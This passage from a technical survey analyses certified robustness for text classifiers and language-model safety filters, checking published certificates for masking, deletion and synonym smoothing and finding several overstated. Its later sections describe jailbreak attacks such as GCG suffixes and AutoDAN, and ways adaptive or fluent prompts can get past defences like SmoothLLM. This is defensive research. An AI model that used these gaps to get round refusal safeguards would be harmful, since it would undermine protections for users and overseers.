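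The limit is also a useful check on published formulas. Cheng and colleagues show a language model random subsets of a prompt's tokens and take a vote on whether it should refuse. Their printed condition for a certificate is

pA − pB > 1 − 2 × overlap

By the argument above, the right-hand side should be 2 − 2 × overlap. For a prompt of 100 tokens with 60 visible in each copy, changing one token leaves an overlap of 0.4, so the printed condition certifies any lead above 20%. The "zebra" classifier has a lead of 100%, yet changing one token switches 60% of the votes and so changes the prediction. Certificates calculated from the printed condition can therefore be false.

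There are ways around the obstacle, but each needs something extra, such as knowledge of the base classifier. If the classifier adds up a score between −1 and 1 for each token, swapping one token changes the total by at most 2, so a total of 5 in favour of A withstands any two swaps without noise. Large language models have no such simple bound.

Another option is to lower the threshold for one of the answers. Delattre and colleagues certify only the verdict "unsafe", and give it whenever the share of noisy copies flagged as unsafe exceeds a threshold well below one half. With a threshold of 10%, the requirement becomes pA − k > 0.1, so a unanimous vote withstands one change even if nearly 90% of the tokens survive. But the filter then also rejects harmless inputs if just over a tenth of their noisy copies look unsafe. To certify a "safe" verdict against one change at the same threshold,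 k would have to be below 0.1. This trade-off is reasonable for a filter whose attackers only want to hide unsafe material.

### When one word reverses the right answer

The goal so far has been to keep the answer the same when the input changes slightly, but this may be the wrong goal for text. Replacing "definitely" with "never" in "I would definitely watch this again" changes the correct label from positive to negative. A classifier with a certified radius of one token at the original sentence must give both sentences the same label, so it is wrong about one of them.

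Heavy noise makes this error likely. To certify robustness to one arbitrary change, the noise has to remove each word from more than half of the copies, so that no single word, such as "zebra", can decide the vote. The same noise removes "not" from most copies of "I would not recommend this film", and the base classifier may well take the remaining words for praise.

Longer reviews usually repeat their verdict in other words, which limits the damage from deleting words. Even so, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell most on IMDB film reviews, from 93.5% without smoothing to 88.3% with 90% of the words deleted. On spam messages it fell by only 0.2 points. They suggest that sentiment may depend more on single words such as "not", although they did not test this separately.

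Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this kind of failure excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered handwritten digits within the certified limits of a provably robust classifier until people read them as different digits. The classifier still gave its original answers, as its certificate guaranteed, but they were now wrong.

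They trace the problem to the distance measure. A distance measure suits a task only if, for any given input, every input with the same right answer is closer than every input with a different one. Counting changed tokens fails this test. "I would never watch this again" is one swap away from the original sentence, while "A film worth seeing twice" means the same as the original but shares almost no words with it. Any radius large enough to include the paraphrase also includes the reversal.

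Embedding distances have a similar weakness, because words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts. "Good" and "bad" both come before "film", so their vectors may be close. Ye and colleagues pushed antonyms apart in their word vectors before using the vectors to choose synonyms.

How much it matters that an edit can change a text's meaning depends on the task. An advertisement with "not" added is still an advertisement, so a spam filter should give the same output after such an edit. For film reviews, a certificate is more useful if the allowed changes preserve the meaning.

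### Random strings and changes of order √N

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far most noisy points can be from an error. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives a counterpart for strings of N random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of these strings, then for large N an attacker can make it wrong on half of them by changing at most about 1.17√N bits in each. A changed string counts as an error only if the classifier's answer is wrong for the new string, so an edit that reverses both the right answer and the classifier's answer does not count.

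The constant comes from the error set that is hardest to reach, the strings with the fewest ones. The number of ones in a random string averages N/2, with a standard deviation of √N/2. The lowest 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so a typical string has to lose 1.16√N ones to reach it. This is the half-space formula −σΦ⁻¹(μ) again, with σ = √N/2. A 400-bit string needs 23 changes, or 6% of its bits, and a 10,000-bit string needs 116, or just over 1%.

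A similar bound holds for a full vocabulary, and the tokens need not be equally common as long as they are independent. Consider the number of changes between a random text and the nearest error. Altering one token changes this number by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far such a quantity can stray from its average, and applying it in both directions gives

median number of changes ≤ √(N/2) × ( √ln(1/μ) + √ln 2 )

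where μ is the probability of an error. For 200 tokens and a 1% error rate, the limit is about 30 changes. It is an upper limit, and practical attacks often need far fewer: three swaps were enough for the disappointed review of the Mel Gibson film.

When a program masks or replaces each token separately to make the noisy copies for a vote, the noise is independent across tokens. If the base classifier is wrong on a fixed share of those copies, most copies are within order √N token changes of an error. As with Gaussian noise, this does not show that the clean text is close to an error.

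Real text is very different from a random string. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated that each character of ordinary English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, given the previous 100 characters. A character chosen at random from 26 letters and a space carries 4.75 bits. Even at the higher estimate, a passage has only about 10³⁹ plausible continuations of 100 characters, out of 10¹⁴³ possible strings, so almost every string in the theorem is gibberish. A classifier could be wrong on 1% of all strings and still be right on every English text, and the theorem's "most strings" need not include any sentence that a person would write.

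Allowing unequal word frequencies doesn't fix this, because the words in a sentence depend on each other, and dependence can remove the effect completely. Suppose a source produces either N copies of "yes" or N copies of "no", with equal probability, and a classifier misclassifies only the second text. Its error rate is 50%, but the only error the source can produce is N word changes away from the first text. English lies somewhere between this source and independent tokens, and the theorem gives no bound for it.

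## Guarantees from masking, replacing and deleting tokens

Noise that masks, replaces or deletes whole tokens gives certificates for text, provided it hides each token in more than half of the randomised copies. The choice of noise determines which edits the certificate covers and how well a classifier can interpret the remaining text.

### Masking all but a few tokens

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, worked out the guarantee for images by blanking out most of the pixels. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, applied it to text in a method called RanMASK. RanMASK makes each noisy copy of an N-token text by keeping the tokens at k random positions and replacing the rest with a mask symbol.

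Suppose an attacker replaces up to r tokens with anything at all, including misspellings and unrelated words. A copy that shows none of the changed positions is identical before and after the attack, so its label stays the same. There are C(N, k) ways to choose the visible positions, and C(N−r, k) of them avoid all the changed ones. The attacker can therefore influence at most this share of the copies:

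Δ = 1 − C(N−r, k) / C(N, k)

In the worst case, all of these copies vote for class A before the attack and none of them afterwards. A keeps its majority if

pA > ½ + Δ

For a text of 100 tokens, the largest number of tokens that each copy may show is:

| Changed tokens | A wins every vote | A wins 90% of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 39 |
| 5 | 12 | 9 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 |

The first column of results assumes a perfect base classifier and an unlimited number of votes. Even then, to cover 20 changes, the classifier must label the text from three of its words. Longer texts are easier because the limit depends mainly on the proportion of visible tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, each copy can show 33 and the guarantee will still cover 20 changes. An article's subject will often be clear from 33 scattered words.

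Unlike the Gaussian certificate, the masking certificate has an upper limit even when the vote shares are known exactly. With 10 of 100 tokens visible, it can never certify robustness to more than six changed tokens.

The classifier must be able to distinguish a missing value from a real one. Levine and Feizi encoded each greyscale pixel as two numbers, its brightness and one minus its brightness, so that two zeros would mark a hidden pixel rather than a black one. BERT needs no special encoding because its pretraining involved filling in masked words. Both groups trained their base classifiers on inputs masked in the same way as those used in the vote.

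On MNIST, with 45 of 784 pixels visible, the vote classified about 97% of digits correctly, and the median certificate covered 8 changed pixels. With only 5 visible pixels, accuracy was about 32%. Attacks on the smoothed classifier had to change a median of 31 pixels, so the certificate is fairly conservative.

### An estimated factor in the bound

Zeng and colleagues use a weaker condition than Levine and Feizi:

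pA > ½ + βΔ

Here β is the share of votes for A among the copies that show at least one changed position. The condition uses β because A can only lose votes it already had. Zeng and colleagues prove that the condition is sufficient, but β depends on which positions the attacker chooses, which nobody knows in advance. Setting β to 1 is always safe and gives back the original condition. They instead estimated β from 200 random sets of positions, found that the average was almost identical to pA, and used pA in its place.

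That agreement was bound to appear because every copy shows exactly k tokens, so a random set of r positions is equally likely to overlap with any copy. β averaged over all such sets therefore equals pA for every base classifier, however fragile. An attacker will pick the positions that matter most, where β can be much higher than pA.

Suppose a text has 100 words, each copy shows 20 of them, and a two-class base classifier relies heavily on the word "excellent". The classifier predicts A on every copy that shows the word and on 60% of the copies that hide it.

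- A's share of the vote is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.
- With β = 0.68, the condition certifies one change, because 0.68 − 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.54.
- An attacker replaces "excellent" with a word that makes the classifier answer B whenever it is visible. A keeps only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the vote and loses.

The true β for this position is 1, and the safe condition correctly gives no certificate. Radii calculated with the estimate are therefore not proven. The difference is small when the vote is nearly unanimous, because pA is then close to 1. With 90% of the vote and 10 of 100 words visible, the estimate certifies five changes and the safe condition certifies four.

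### Published radii for masking

RanMASK's best-known result is that more than half of the texts in AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics, withstand any change to five words. For SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, the figure is two words. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeat both figures in the journal version, which has the same title. *MaskPure* (2024), which proposes a related defence, lists the AG News results by masking rate. The last column below is the most that masking at each rate could certify with a unanimous vote, ignoring rounding:

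| Words masked | Accuracy | Published median radius | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 |

Four of the six published medians are higher than the method allows. With 40% of the words masked, a changed word is visible in 60% of the copies, so neither the safe condition nor the one with the estimated β can certify robustness to even one changed word. The likely cause is that the program, as described in 2021, raises r from zero until the condition fails and then returns that r, which is the first number of changes it could not certify. *MaskPure* reports a median of 1 for its own method at a masking rate of only 10%, which suggests the same error.

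If this procedure also produced the headline figures, they should be four words for AG News and one for SST-2, before any correction for β. These are still guarantees against arbitrary changes, and the accuracies are unaffected.

### Random replacement

In 2019, Lee and colleagues smoothed discrete inputs by replacing values at random instead of hiding them. For text, each token has some chance of turning into a random token from the vocabulary. The certificate again covers any replacement of up to r tokens, but its condition is harder to calculate. As Delattre and colleagues explain, the worst base classifier follows the same principle as for Gaussian noise, assigning A to the copies that lose the most probability until A's observed share is used up. With discrete noise, finding this classifier is a fractional knapsack problem.

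In principle, replacement can overcome the one-half obstacle if A also wins the vote among the rare copies in which the attacker's new word appears by chance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a quarter of the tokens replaced, a particular word appears by chance at a particular position in one copy out of 200,000. Certifying one arbitrary swap at 99.9% confidence would therefore take about two million votes, all for A.

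Masking pixels worked better than replacing them at random in Levine and Feizi's image tests. The median certificate for masking covered 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, compared with 4 and 1 for Lee's replacement method. A plausible reason is that a network can ignore masked pixels but has to infer which pixels were randomly replaced.

### Synonym lists

SAFER, a method by Ye and colleagues, is designed for attackers who only replace words with listed synonyms. It uses two lists for each word. The attack list contains words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the word's own vector. The noise list contains up to 100 of the closest words connected to the word by a chain of synonyms. To make a noisy copy of a text, SAFER replaces every word with a random word from that word's noise list.

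Two synonyms usually have similar noise lists, so swapping one for the other barely changes the distribution of noisy copies. For each word, let q be the smallest share of its noise list that also appears on the noise list of one of its allowed synonyms. The noise acts on each word separately, so the overlaps multiply. If q₁ to q_R are the R smallest values in the text, the vote withstands any R synonym swaps when

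pA − pB > 2 × ( 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R )

Suppose an attacker can swap 30 words in a review and each has a q of 0.99. The overlap after all 30 swaps is 0.74, so a lead of just over 52% is enough. To cover 30 arbitrary changes in 100 words, masking would have to leave only one word visible at a time. If a chain of synonyms has fewer than 100 members, they all share one noise list, so q is 1 and swapping one for another doesn't change the vote.

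Ye and colleagues trained the base classifier on randomly substituted text and let the attacker swap every word at once. On IMDB film reviews, an ordinary BERT classifier classified 91% of reviews correctly without an attack and 20.1% under attack. The smoothed version had a certified accuracy of 87.35%. On Amazon reviews, a smaller network had a certified accuracy of 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for the best earlier method, which tracks the possible range of values through every layer of the network.

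The length of the noise list has to be a compromise, as these IMDB results for the smaller network show:

| Longest noise list | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 words | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 words | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 words | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 words | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Short substitution lists overlap too little to certify many answers. With very long lists, nearly every correct answer is certified, but the random substitutions destroy much of the text's meaning.

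The guarantee holds only if the attacker keeps to the list. A misspelling such as "fo0tba1l" may share no noise words with "football", in which case the overlap after that one change is zero and the certificate gives no protection. Zeng and colleagues object that defenders can't know an attacker's list, since existing attacks use up to 50 synonyms for a word, generate new ones with BERT or alter single letters. Ye and colleagues left such attacks to later work.

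Still, the restriction has an advantage over masking because most swaps on a good synonym list preserve the meaning, so the correct label normally stays the same.

### Deletion and edit distance

Neither masking nor replacement covers inserted or deleted words, which shift every later word to a new position. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, so it counts each inserted or deleted word as one change.

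Randomised deletion gives a certificate for edit distance. RS-Del introduced it in 2023, initially for detecting malware, and CERT-ED applied it to ordinary text in 2024. The noise deletes each token with probability p and closes the gaps. To compare a text x with an altered text x′, let z be the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both in the same order, and write |x| for the length of x. The argument has three steps:

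1. A noisy copy of x contains only tokens from z if the noise has deleted the other |x| − |z| tokens, which has probability p^(|x|−|z|).
2. Copies outside this group can supply at most 1 − p^(|x|−|z|) of A's votes. The rest of A's share must come from inside it.
3. Deleting tokens from x′ can produce every copy in the group as well. Each is p^(|x′|−|x|) times as likely to arise from x′ as from x.

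Together these give

A's share at x′ ≥ p^(|x′|−|x|) × ( pA − 1 + p^(|x|−|z|) )

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) derives the same bound, apart from a term typically below 10⁻⁷, from a more general theorem.

With 90% of the tokens deleted, A needs 84% of the vote to withstand four replacements, 76% for four insertions and 67% for four deletions. Replacements are always the hardest case, because they remove a shared token and add a foreign one. A certificate for r replacements therefore covers every mixture of r edits. The condition for replacements alone is pA > 3/2 − pʳ, which is practically the same as with masking. Deleting tokens instead of masking them therefore extends the guarantee to insertions and deletions with practically no increase in the required vote.

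### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate treats a two-line message and a long article alike, although the article can lose far more words before it becomes unreadable. AdaptDel sets the rate to

deletion rate = 1 − k/|x|, but never below a chosen minimum

so that about k words remain, whatever the length of the text. With k = 27, a text of 270 words loses 90% of them and one of 540 words loses 95%. At a fixed rate of 90%, a unanimous vote certifies at most six edits. At 95% it could certify about thirteen.

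An attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate, so the same shortened copy has a different probability under the two texts, even when neither contains a foreign word. The ratio of the two probabilities depends on how many words the copy has. Huang and colleagues solve this problem with another knapsack calculation, which assigns A's votes to copies of different lengths in the most damaging way. The program repeats the calculation for every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to r, but it needs to collect votes only once, on the original text.

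A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best k for each group. All the methods below used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with 4,000 noisy copies for each certificate and 95% confidence. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, followed by the average certified radius in words, with a misclassified text counting as zero:

| Method | Yelp reviews | IMDB | SpamAssassin | LUN news |
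|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 69.3% | 93.5% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 57.2%, 0.61 | 86.9%, 2.33 | 97.7%, 5.09 | 97.9%, 4.83 |
| CERT-ED, 90% deleted | 58.6%, 0.75 | 88.3%, 2.35 | 97.8%, 5.03 | 98.2%, 4.94 |
| AdaptDel, at least 90% | 57.0%, 0.99 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 97.9%, 5.65 |
| AdaptDel+ | 56.2%, 0.77 | 88.1%, 2.77 | 96.9%, 12.35 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

RanMASK's radii count only replacements, so an equal radius in the other rows is a stronger guarantee. AdaptDel improves on the fixed rate by 14% to 32%. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the radius on spam and news, but much of that gain probably comes from deleting more words. Plain AdaptDel with a minimum deletion rate of 95% reached a radius of 11.58 and 97.7% accuracy on SpamAssassin.

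Huang and colleagues also report certified regions up to 30 orders of magnitude larger, but this increase corresponds to only four or five extra edits. They measure a region's size by counting all the texts within the certified radius, and a single edit to a typical news article allows more than ten million variants.

How much deletion a text can tolerate depends heavily on the task. A dozen scattered words are enough to recognise an advertisement, but often not enough to tell a three-star review from a four-star one. On SpamAssassin, raising AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 50% to 95% lowered accuracy by only half a point, while the average radius rose from 0.53 to 11.58. On Yelp, where the classifier predicts one of five ratings, accuracy fell from 67.9% to 48.4% and the average radius reached only 1.41.

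Attacks that aren't limited to the certified radius still reduce accuracy considerably. Huang and colleagues ran TextFooler, a program that swaps important words for similar ones, on 200 IMDB reviews. AdaptDel's accuracy fell from 86% to 48.5% and CERT-ED's from 88% to 53%. An adversarially trained network fell from 94% to 10%, but it held up better than the smoothed classifiers against an attack that could also insert and delete words.

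### What training on noisy text adds

As with images, training on noisy copies only raises the vote shares. Clean measurements of the size of this effect are hard to find. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested masking on Alpaca, a language model, without training it for the task. The vote was right on 82% of AG News articles, compared with 91% to 96% for RanMASK's trained classifiers. But Alpaca was right on only 85% of unmasked articles, so most of the gap is not due to masking.

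Training with deletion is fairly fast because the copies are so short. On IMDB, one pass through the training data took 258 seconds with ordinary training, 341 with masking, 128 with a fixed deletion rate and 50 with AdaptDel. Noisy training needed more passes, but AdaptDel still finished in a little over half the time of ordinary training. Certification is also faster, taking 3.3 seconds per review with fixed deletion compared with 13.3 with masking.

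### Language models as denoisers

Few users can retrain a large language model, and many can't see its weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the model fill in the masked words in each copy so that the sentence reads naturally, and then classify the result. When too few words remain for a sensible guess, the program removes the masks instead. As with image denoisers, the certificate stays valid because the repair step uses only the masked copy.

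This raised certified accuracy over plain masking by 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News (apparently relative gains) with up to 5% of the words changed. Accuracy without an attack rose from 84% to 90% on SST-2, slightly above the unsmoothed model's 89%. The improvement in the vote is convincing, but Zhang and colleagues take their certification procedure from RanMASK, so their radii depend on the same estimate of β.

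The repair step requires an extra call to the language model for every noisy copy. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, avoid this cost in four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The program picks random positions and replaces the words there with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and similar sources.
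3. It groups the resulting copies by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
4. The remaining copies vote, and the program calculates a radius with a version of the masking formula.

Wang and colleagues report that this method is about 6.8 times faster than self-denoising. With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average radius on AG News was 3.51 words, compared with 3.08 for self-denoising and 2.78 for RanMASK. Attacks also succeeded less often.

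The proof doesn't support these radii, however. It assumes that a copy is the same before and after the attack whenever the changed word is among the hidden ones. That is true of masking, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If an attacker replaces "thoughtful" with "polite", the copies that should hide the change will contain synonyms of "polite". SAFER accounts for this by calculating how much the two noise lists overlap, but *CluCERT* does not.

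The other steps also cause problems. Khilji and colleagues showed that discarding copies before the count can produce false certificates for images. The theorem about grouping shows that the radius grows if grouping raises the winning class's share and lowers the others, but it does not prove that grouping has this effect. Changing one word may also change which words the first step keeps. The formula contains a factor like β, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that replacing it with pA assumes independence. The lower success rate of attacks is useful evidence, but it does not certify robustness.

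### Inputs with both tokens and numbers

Some classifiers take a picture with a caption, or a form with both amounts and categories, and an attacker can alter both parts at once. Certifying each part separately and combining the two radii does not guarantee robustness to such an attack, because each certificate assumes that the other part stays the same. Delattre and colleagues (2026) prove that the worst classifier for a joint attack is generally not a combination of the worst classifiers for the separate attacks.

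Their hybrid smoothing adds token noise to the discrete part and independent Gaussian noise to the continuous part. They then rank noisy copies by a single number, the product of the two density ratios. With masking as the token noise, their theorem reduces to a short formula. If h is the overlap that remains after the token changes and ε is the L2 length of the change to the image, A's share after both is at least

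h × Φ( Φ⁻¹( (pA − 1 + h)/h ) − ε/σ )

This is the Gaussian bound when h = 1 and the masking bound when ε = 0. Suppose A has 95% of the vote, σ is 0.5 and the noise masks each token with probability 0.9. Separate certificates would allow five changed tokens or an image change of length 0.82. The joint certificate allows an image change of length 0.73 with one changed token, but only 0.18 with five.

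Delattre and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier that predicts income from census records. When the attacker could change only the numerical fields, more than 30% of the records had a correct prediction certified at radius 1.9. If the attacker could also change two categories, no predictions were certified beyond radius 0.75.

They also applied the joint method to a safety filter for pictures with text, replacing tokens at random. The certified image radius averaged 3.76 when the attacker could add one token at the end, compared with 3.99 when the text stayed fixed. These radii are large mainly because the filter labels an input "unsafe" if even 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe. Against arbitrary changes to the existing text, the joint method covered only 0.33 tokens on average, while a certificate for the text alone covered 1.02. Certifying one input took about 500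 seconds on a current data-centre processor, roughly three times as long as certifying the image alone.

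## What the guarantees cover for language model prompts

A chatbot rarely refuses the same request in the same words twice, so a vote over its replies can't simply count matching text. The usual solution is a judge, a program that labels each reply as refusal or compliance. The language model and the judge together form a two-class classifier, and the certificates for masking and deletion apply to it as they do to a classifier of film reviews. Developers mostly want such certificates against jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

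### The judge's label and the reply

A certificate for a harmful request x would prove that the vote is still "refuse" for every prompt within a stated number of edits of x. It would not cover the wording or quality of any reply. Only refusals need this protection, because an attacker gains little by getting a harmless question refused.

In *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the system sends the user its reply to a noisy copy whose label agrees with the vote. In a variant meant to improve ordinary answers, it replies to the unaltered prompt whenever the vote comes out safe. As described, this variant would let through any attack that works on the original prompt but fails on the noisy copies, which is hard to reconcile with the robustness the paper reports for it.

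A judge can be wrong in both directions. When the noise is heavy, models often reply that the question is a series of unrelated words, and Robey and colleagues note that several judges count this as a jailbreak. Mistaking a harmful reply for a refusal is worse, because the user can then get harmful text even when the certificate is valid.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on replies from attacked models and found them only slightly better than chance on average. The test was harsh because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of these 6,642 replies were harmful and the rest were false alarms. The results show that agreement with people on ordinary test sets is a poor guide to accuracy under attack, but not how often judges miss harmful replies that the first judge didn't flag.

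### SmoothLLM and the fragility of a given attack

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes a random 5% to 20% of the characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the judge's labels. Robey and colleagues designed it mainly for attacks that append a string of odd-looking text, called a suffix, to a harmful request. They had noticed that these suffixes often stop working when a tenth of their characters change.

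In their 2023 tests, a suffix attack called GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to the language model Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. With more than six copies and random character swaps, both rates fell below 1%. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. SmoothLLM cut the success rate from 95.2% to 8.6% on Vicuna, but only from 19.4% to 12.0% on the more recent Qwen2.5. It also lowered Qwen2.5's score on a test of following ordinary instructions from 61.6% to 31.3%.

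SmoothLLM comes with a formula for the probability that the vote defeats an attack. The formula assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack works while fewer than k suffix characters have changed and fails as soon as k or more have. Let α be the probability that one noisy copy defeats the attack, which is the chance that the noise changes at least k suffix characters. With N copies and ties counted as safe,

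P[ the vote defeats the attack ] = sum over t ≥ N/2 of C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

In Robey and colleagues' Llama 2 attacks, the average prompt has 168 characters and the average suffix has 95. For a prompt of these lengths, with noise that picks 16 characters in each of ten copies, one copy defeats the attack with probability α = 0.78 if k is 8, and the vote does so with probability 0.99. If k is 12, these probabilities fall to 0.09 and 0.001, and if k is more than 16, the formula gives zero. Voting makes the more likely result for a single copy even more likely, so it helps when α is well above one half and does harm when α is well below it.

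The number k describes a single suffix. A guarantee for the request itself would require a proof that no suffix has a large k, and the theory does not limit k. An attacker who knows about the defence can look for a suffix that withstands more character changes, or write a fluent prompt that still works with a few typing errors. Robey and colleagues attacked a stand-in for SmoothLLM directly and found the resulting suffixes no stronger than before, but a better attack may still exist.

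Without the assumption, the one-half obstacle applies to SmoothLLM. Its noise leaves at least 80% of the characters unchanged, so its certified radius in the usual sense is zero.

### Guarantees based on measured attack success

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found no sharp threshold. As more characters changed, the success rate of attacks fell roughly exponentially and then levelled off above zero. They therefore call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if it still works with probability at most ε once the noise has changed at least k of its characters. This gives

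α ≥ (1 − ε) × P[ the noise changes at least k suffix characters ]

and the formula for the vote stays the same. Setting ε to zero essentially restores the old guarantee.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants to stop 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2. On the fitted curve, the success rate is below 5% once six characters have changed, so k is 6 and ε is 0.05. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 24 altered characters, α is then at least 0.93. They suggest ten copies, though two would be enough by their formula.

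The calculation has a gap because the formula needs the failure probability for each suffix, but the 5% is an average over many suffixes. If one suffix in twenty survived any noise and the others survived none, the measured rate would still be 5%, and the formula would give a success rate above 99.9% with ten copies. But the vote would still fail on the same 5% of suffixes, however many copies it used.

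The fitted values also apply to only one model and one type of attack. Fluent attacks written by another language model kept a higher success rate as characters were changed, so they need different values, and there are no values for an attack that nobody has measured. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt the suffix to the noisy copies. Their version describes known attacks more realistically than the original, but it still only predicts results for those attacks and does not bound the worst one.

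The "guaranteed" defence of Lin and colleagues has the same limitation. It alters each copy of the prompt and then repairs it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing. Their theorem says that the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if a single copy leads to a refusal with probability at least

½ + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N )

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, the required refusal rate is 0.89. Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but an exact calculation requires only 0.70. Either way, the guarantee depends on knowing the refusal rate for the attack at hand. Lin and colleagues get it by assuming that refusals increase with noise at some minimum rate, which they call a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change and doesn't guarantee that it rises. In their tests, the defence stopped every GCG attack on Vicuna, but fluent attacks from AutoDAN-Turbo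 still succeeded 38% of the time.

### Fine-tuning on masked prompts

The framework of Cheng and colleagues is designed for worst-case perturbations, and it adds noise training to the vote over random subsets of a prompt's tokens. The fixed parts of the prompt, such as the developer's instructions, always stay visible. The framework hides the user's tokens outside each subset by blocking the model's attention to them, so the visible tokens keep their positions.

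An ordinary language model copes badly with such fragments. Cheng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to give the right safety label to prompts with a random share of tokens hidden. The training data included four fifths of AdvBench, a standard collection of 520 harmful requests. With 70% of the user's tokens visible, the results against three automated attacks were:

| Attack | Success without defence | Success with fine-tuning and vote |
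|---|---|---|
| GCG | 84.2% | 1.2% |
| TAP | 68.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 72.1% | 1.5% |

Accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 96.5% to 94.1%, compared with 74.3% for SmoothLLM. It isn't clear what this accuracy measures, because Cheng and colleagues define it as the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but elsewhere report an MMLU score of 67.9% for the same setting.

The drop in attack success is large and may well be real, but the comparison doesn't include a fine-tuned model without the vote or a vote without the fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much the training on masked prompts contributed. The judge was a version of Llama-Guard-3, one of the four judges that performed poorly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

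The certificate needs separate treatment. Let ρ be the overlap, here the share of noisy copies that show none of the changed tokens. The theorem as stated, and the program that calculates the radii, require only a lead above 1 − 2ρ, which the "zebra" classifier showed to be too little. The printed proof itself arrives at the correct condition:

pA − pB > 2 − 2ρ

With 70% of the tokens visible, one changed token leaves an overlap of 0.3, and the lead would have to exceed 1.4. No lead can exceed 1, so the proof certifies nothing at this setting, yet the reported median radius is eight tokens. The table compares the reported radii with the most that the proved condition allows for a long prompt and a unanimous vote:

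| Tokens visible | Reported median radius | Highest radius the proof allows | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 40% | 18 | 1 | 62.4% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

Some of the reported radii are too large even for the weaker condition, so the error in the theorem cannot be the only problem with these figures. With 70% of tokens visible, eight changed tokens leave an overlap of at most 0.000066, and that condition then requires a lead above 0.99987. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 votes at 99.9% confidence, which can prove a lead of at most 0.99986, even if every vote agrees. Their reported average radius of 14.6 against GCG would require more than a hundred million votes.

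The masking theorem is sound, so a corrected certificate is possible. Showing the model 40% of the user's tokens could certify robustness to one changed token, but its MMLU score would be about six points lower than with 90% shown. Certifying robustness to six changed tokens would halve the score.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, get much larger certificates without noise or a majority vote. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels the prompt itself as harmful or safe. For attacks that append text, it works as follows:

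1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check must reject the attacked prompt, whatever the attacker added. For any set of harmful requests, the detection rate under attack is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on the clean requests.

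The certificate depends entirely on that clean detection rate. A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of the AdvBench requests. A small trained classifier, DistilBERT, flagged all 120 requests in its test set, but it was trained on other requests from the same collection. A harmful request of an unfamiliar kind may get past the filter without any attack. The certificate does not require the filter itself to be robust to attacks. DistilBERT on its own missed every harmful request once an attack had added 20 tokens.

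A majority vote does much worse at this task. Kumar and colleagues show that a vote over the same shortened versions can certify at most d/2 added tokens, because most versions of a heavily attacked prompt still contain part of the attack. Random deletion does even worse, because the edit-distance bound requires a deletion rate above 96.6% to cover 20 added tokens. The AdvBench requests average 16 tokens, so at that rate more than half of the noisy copies of a typical request would be empty. The vote could then refuse the request only if the model refused empty text, but then the vote would refuse every prompt of that length.

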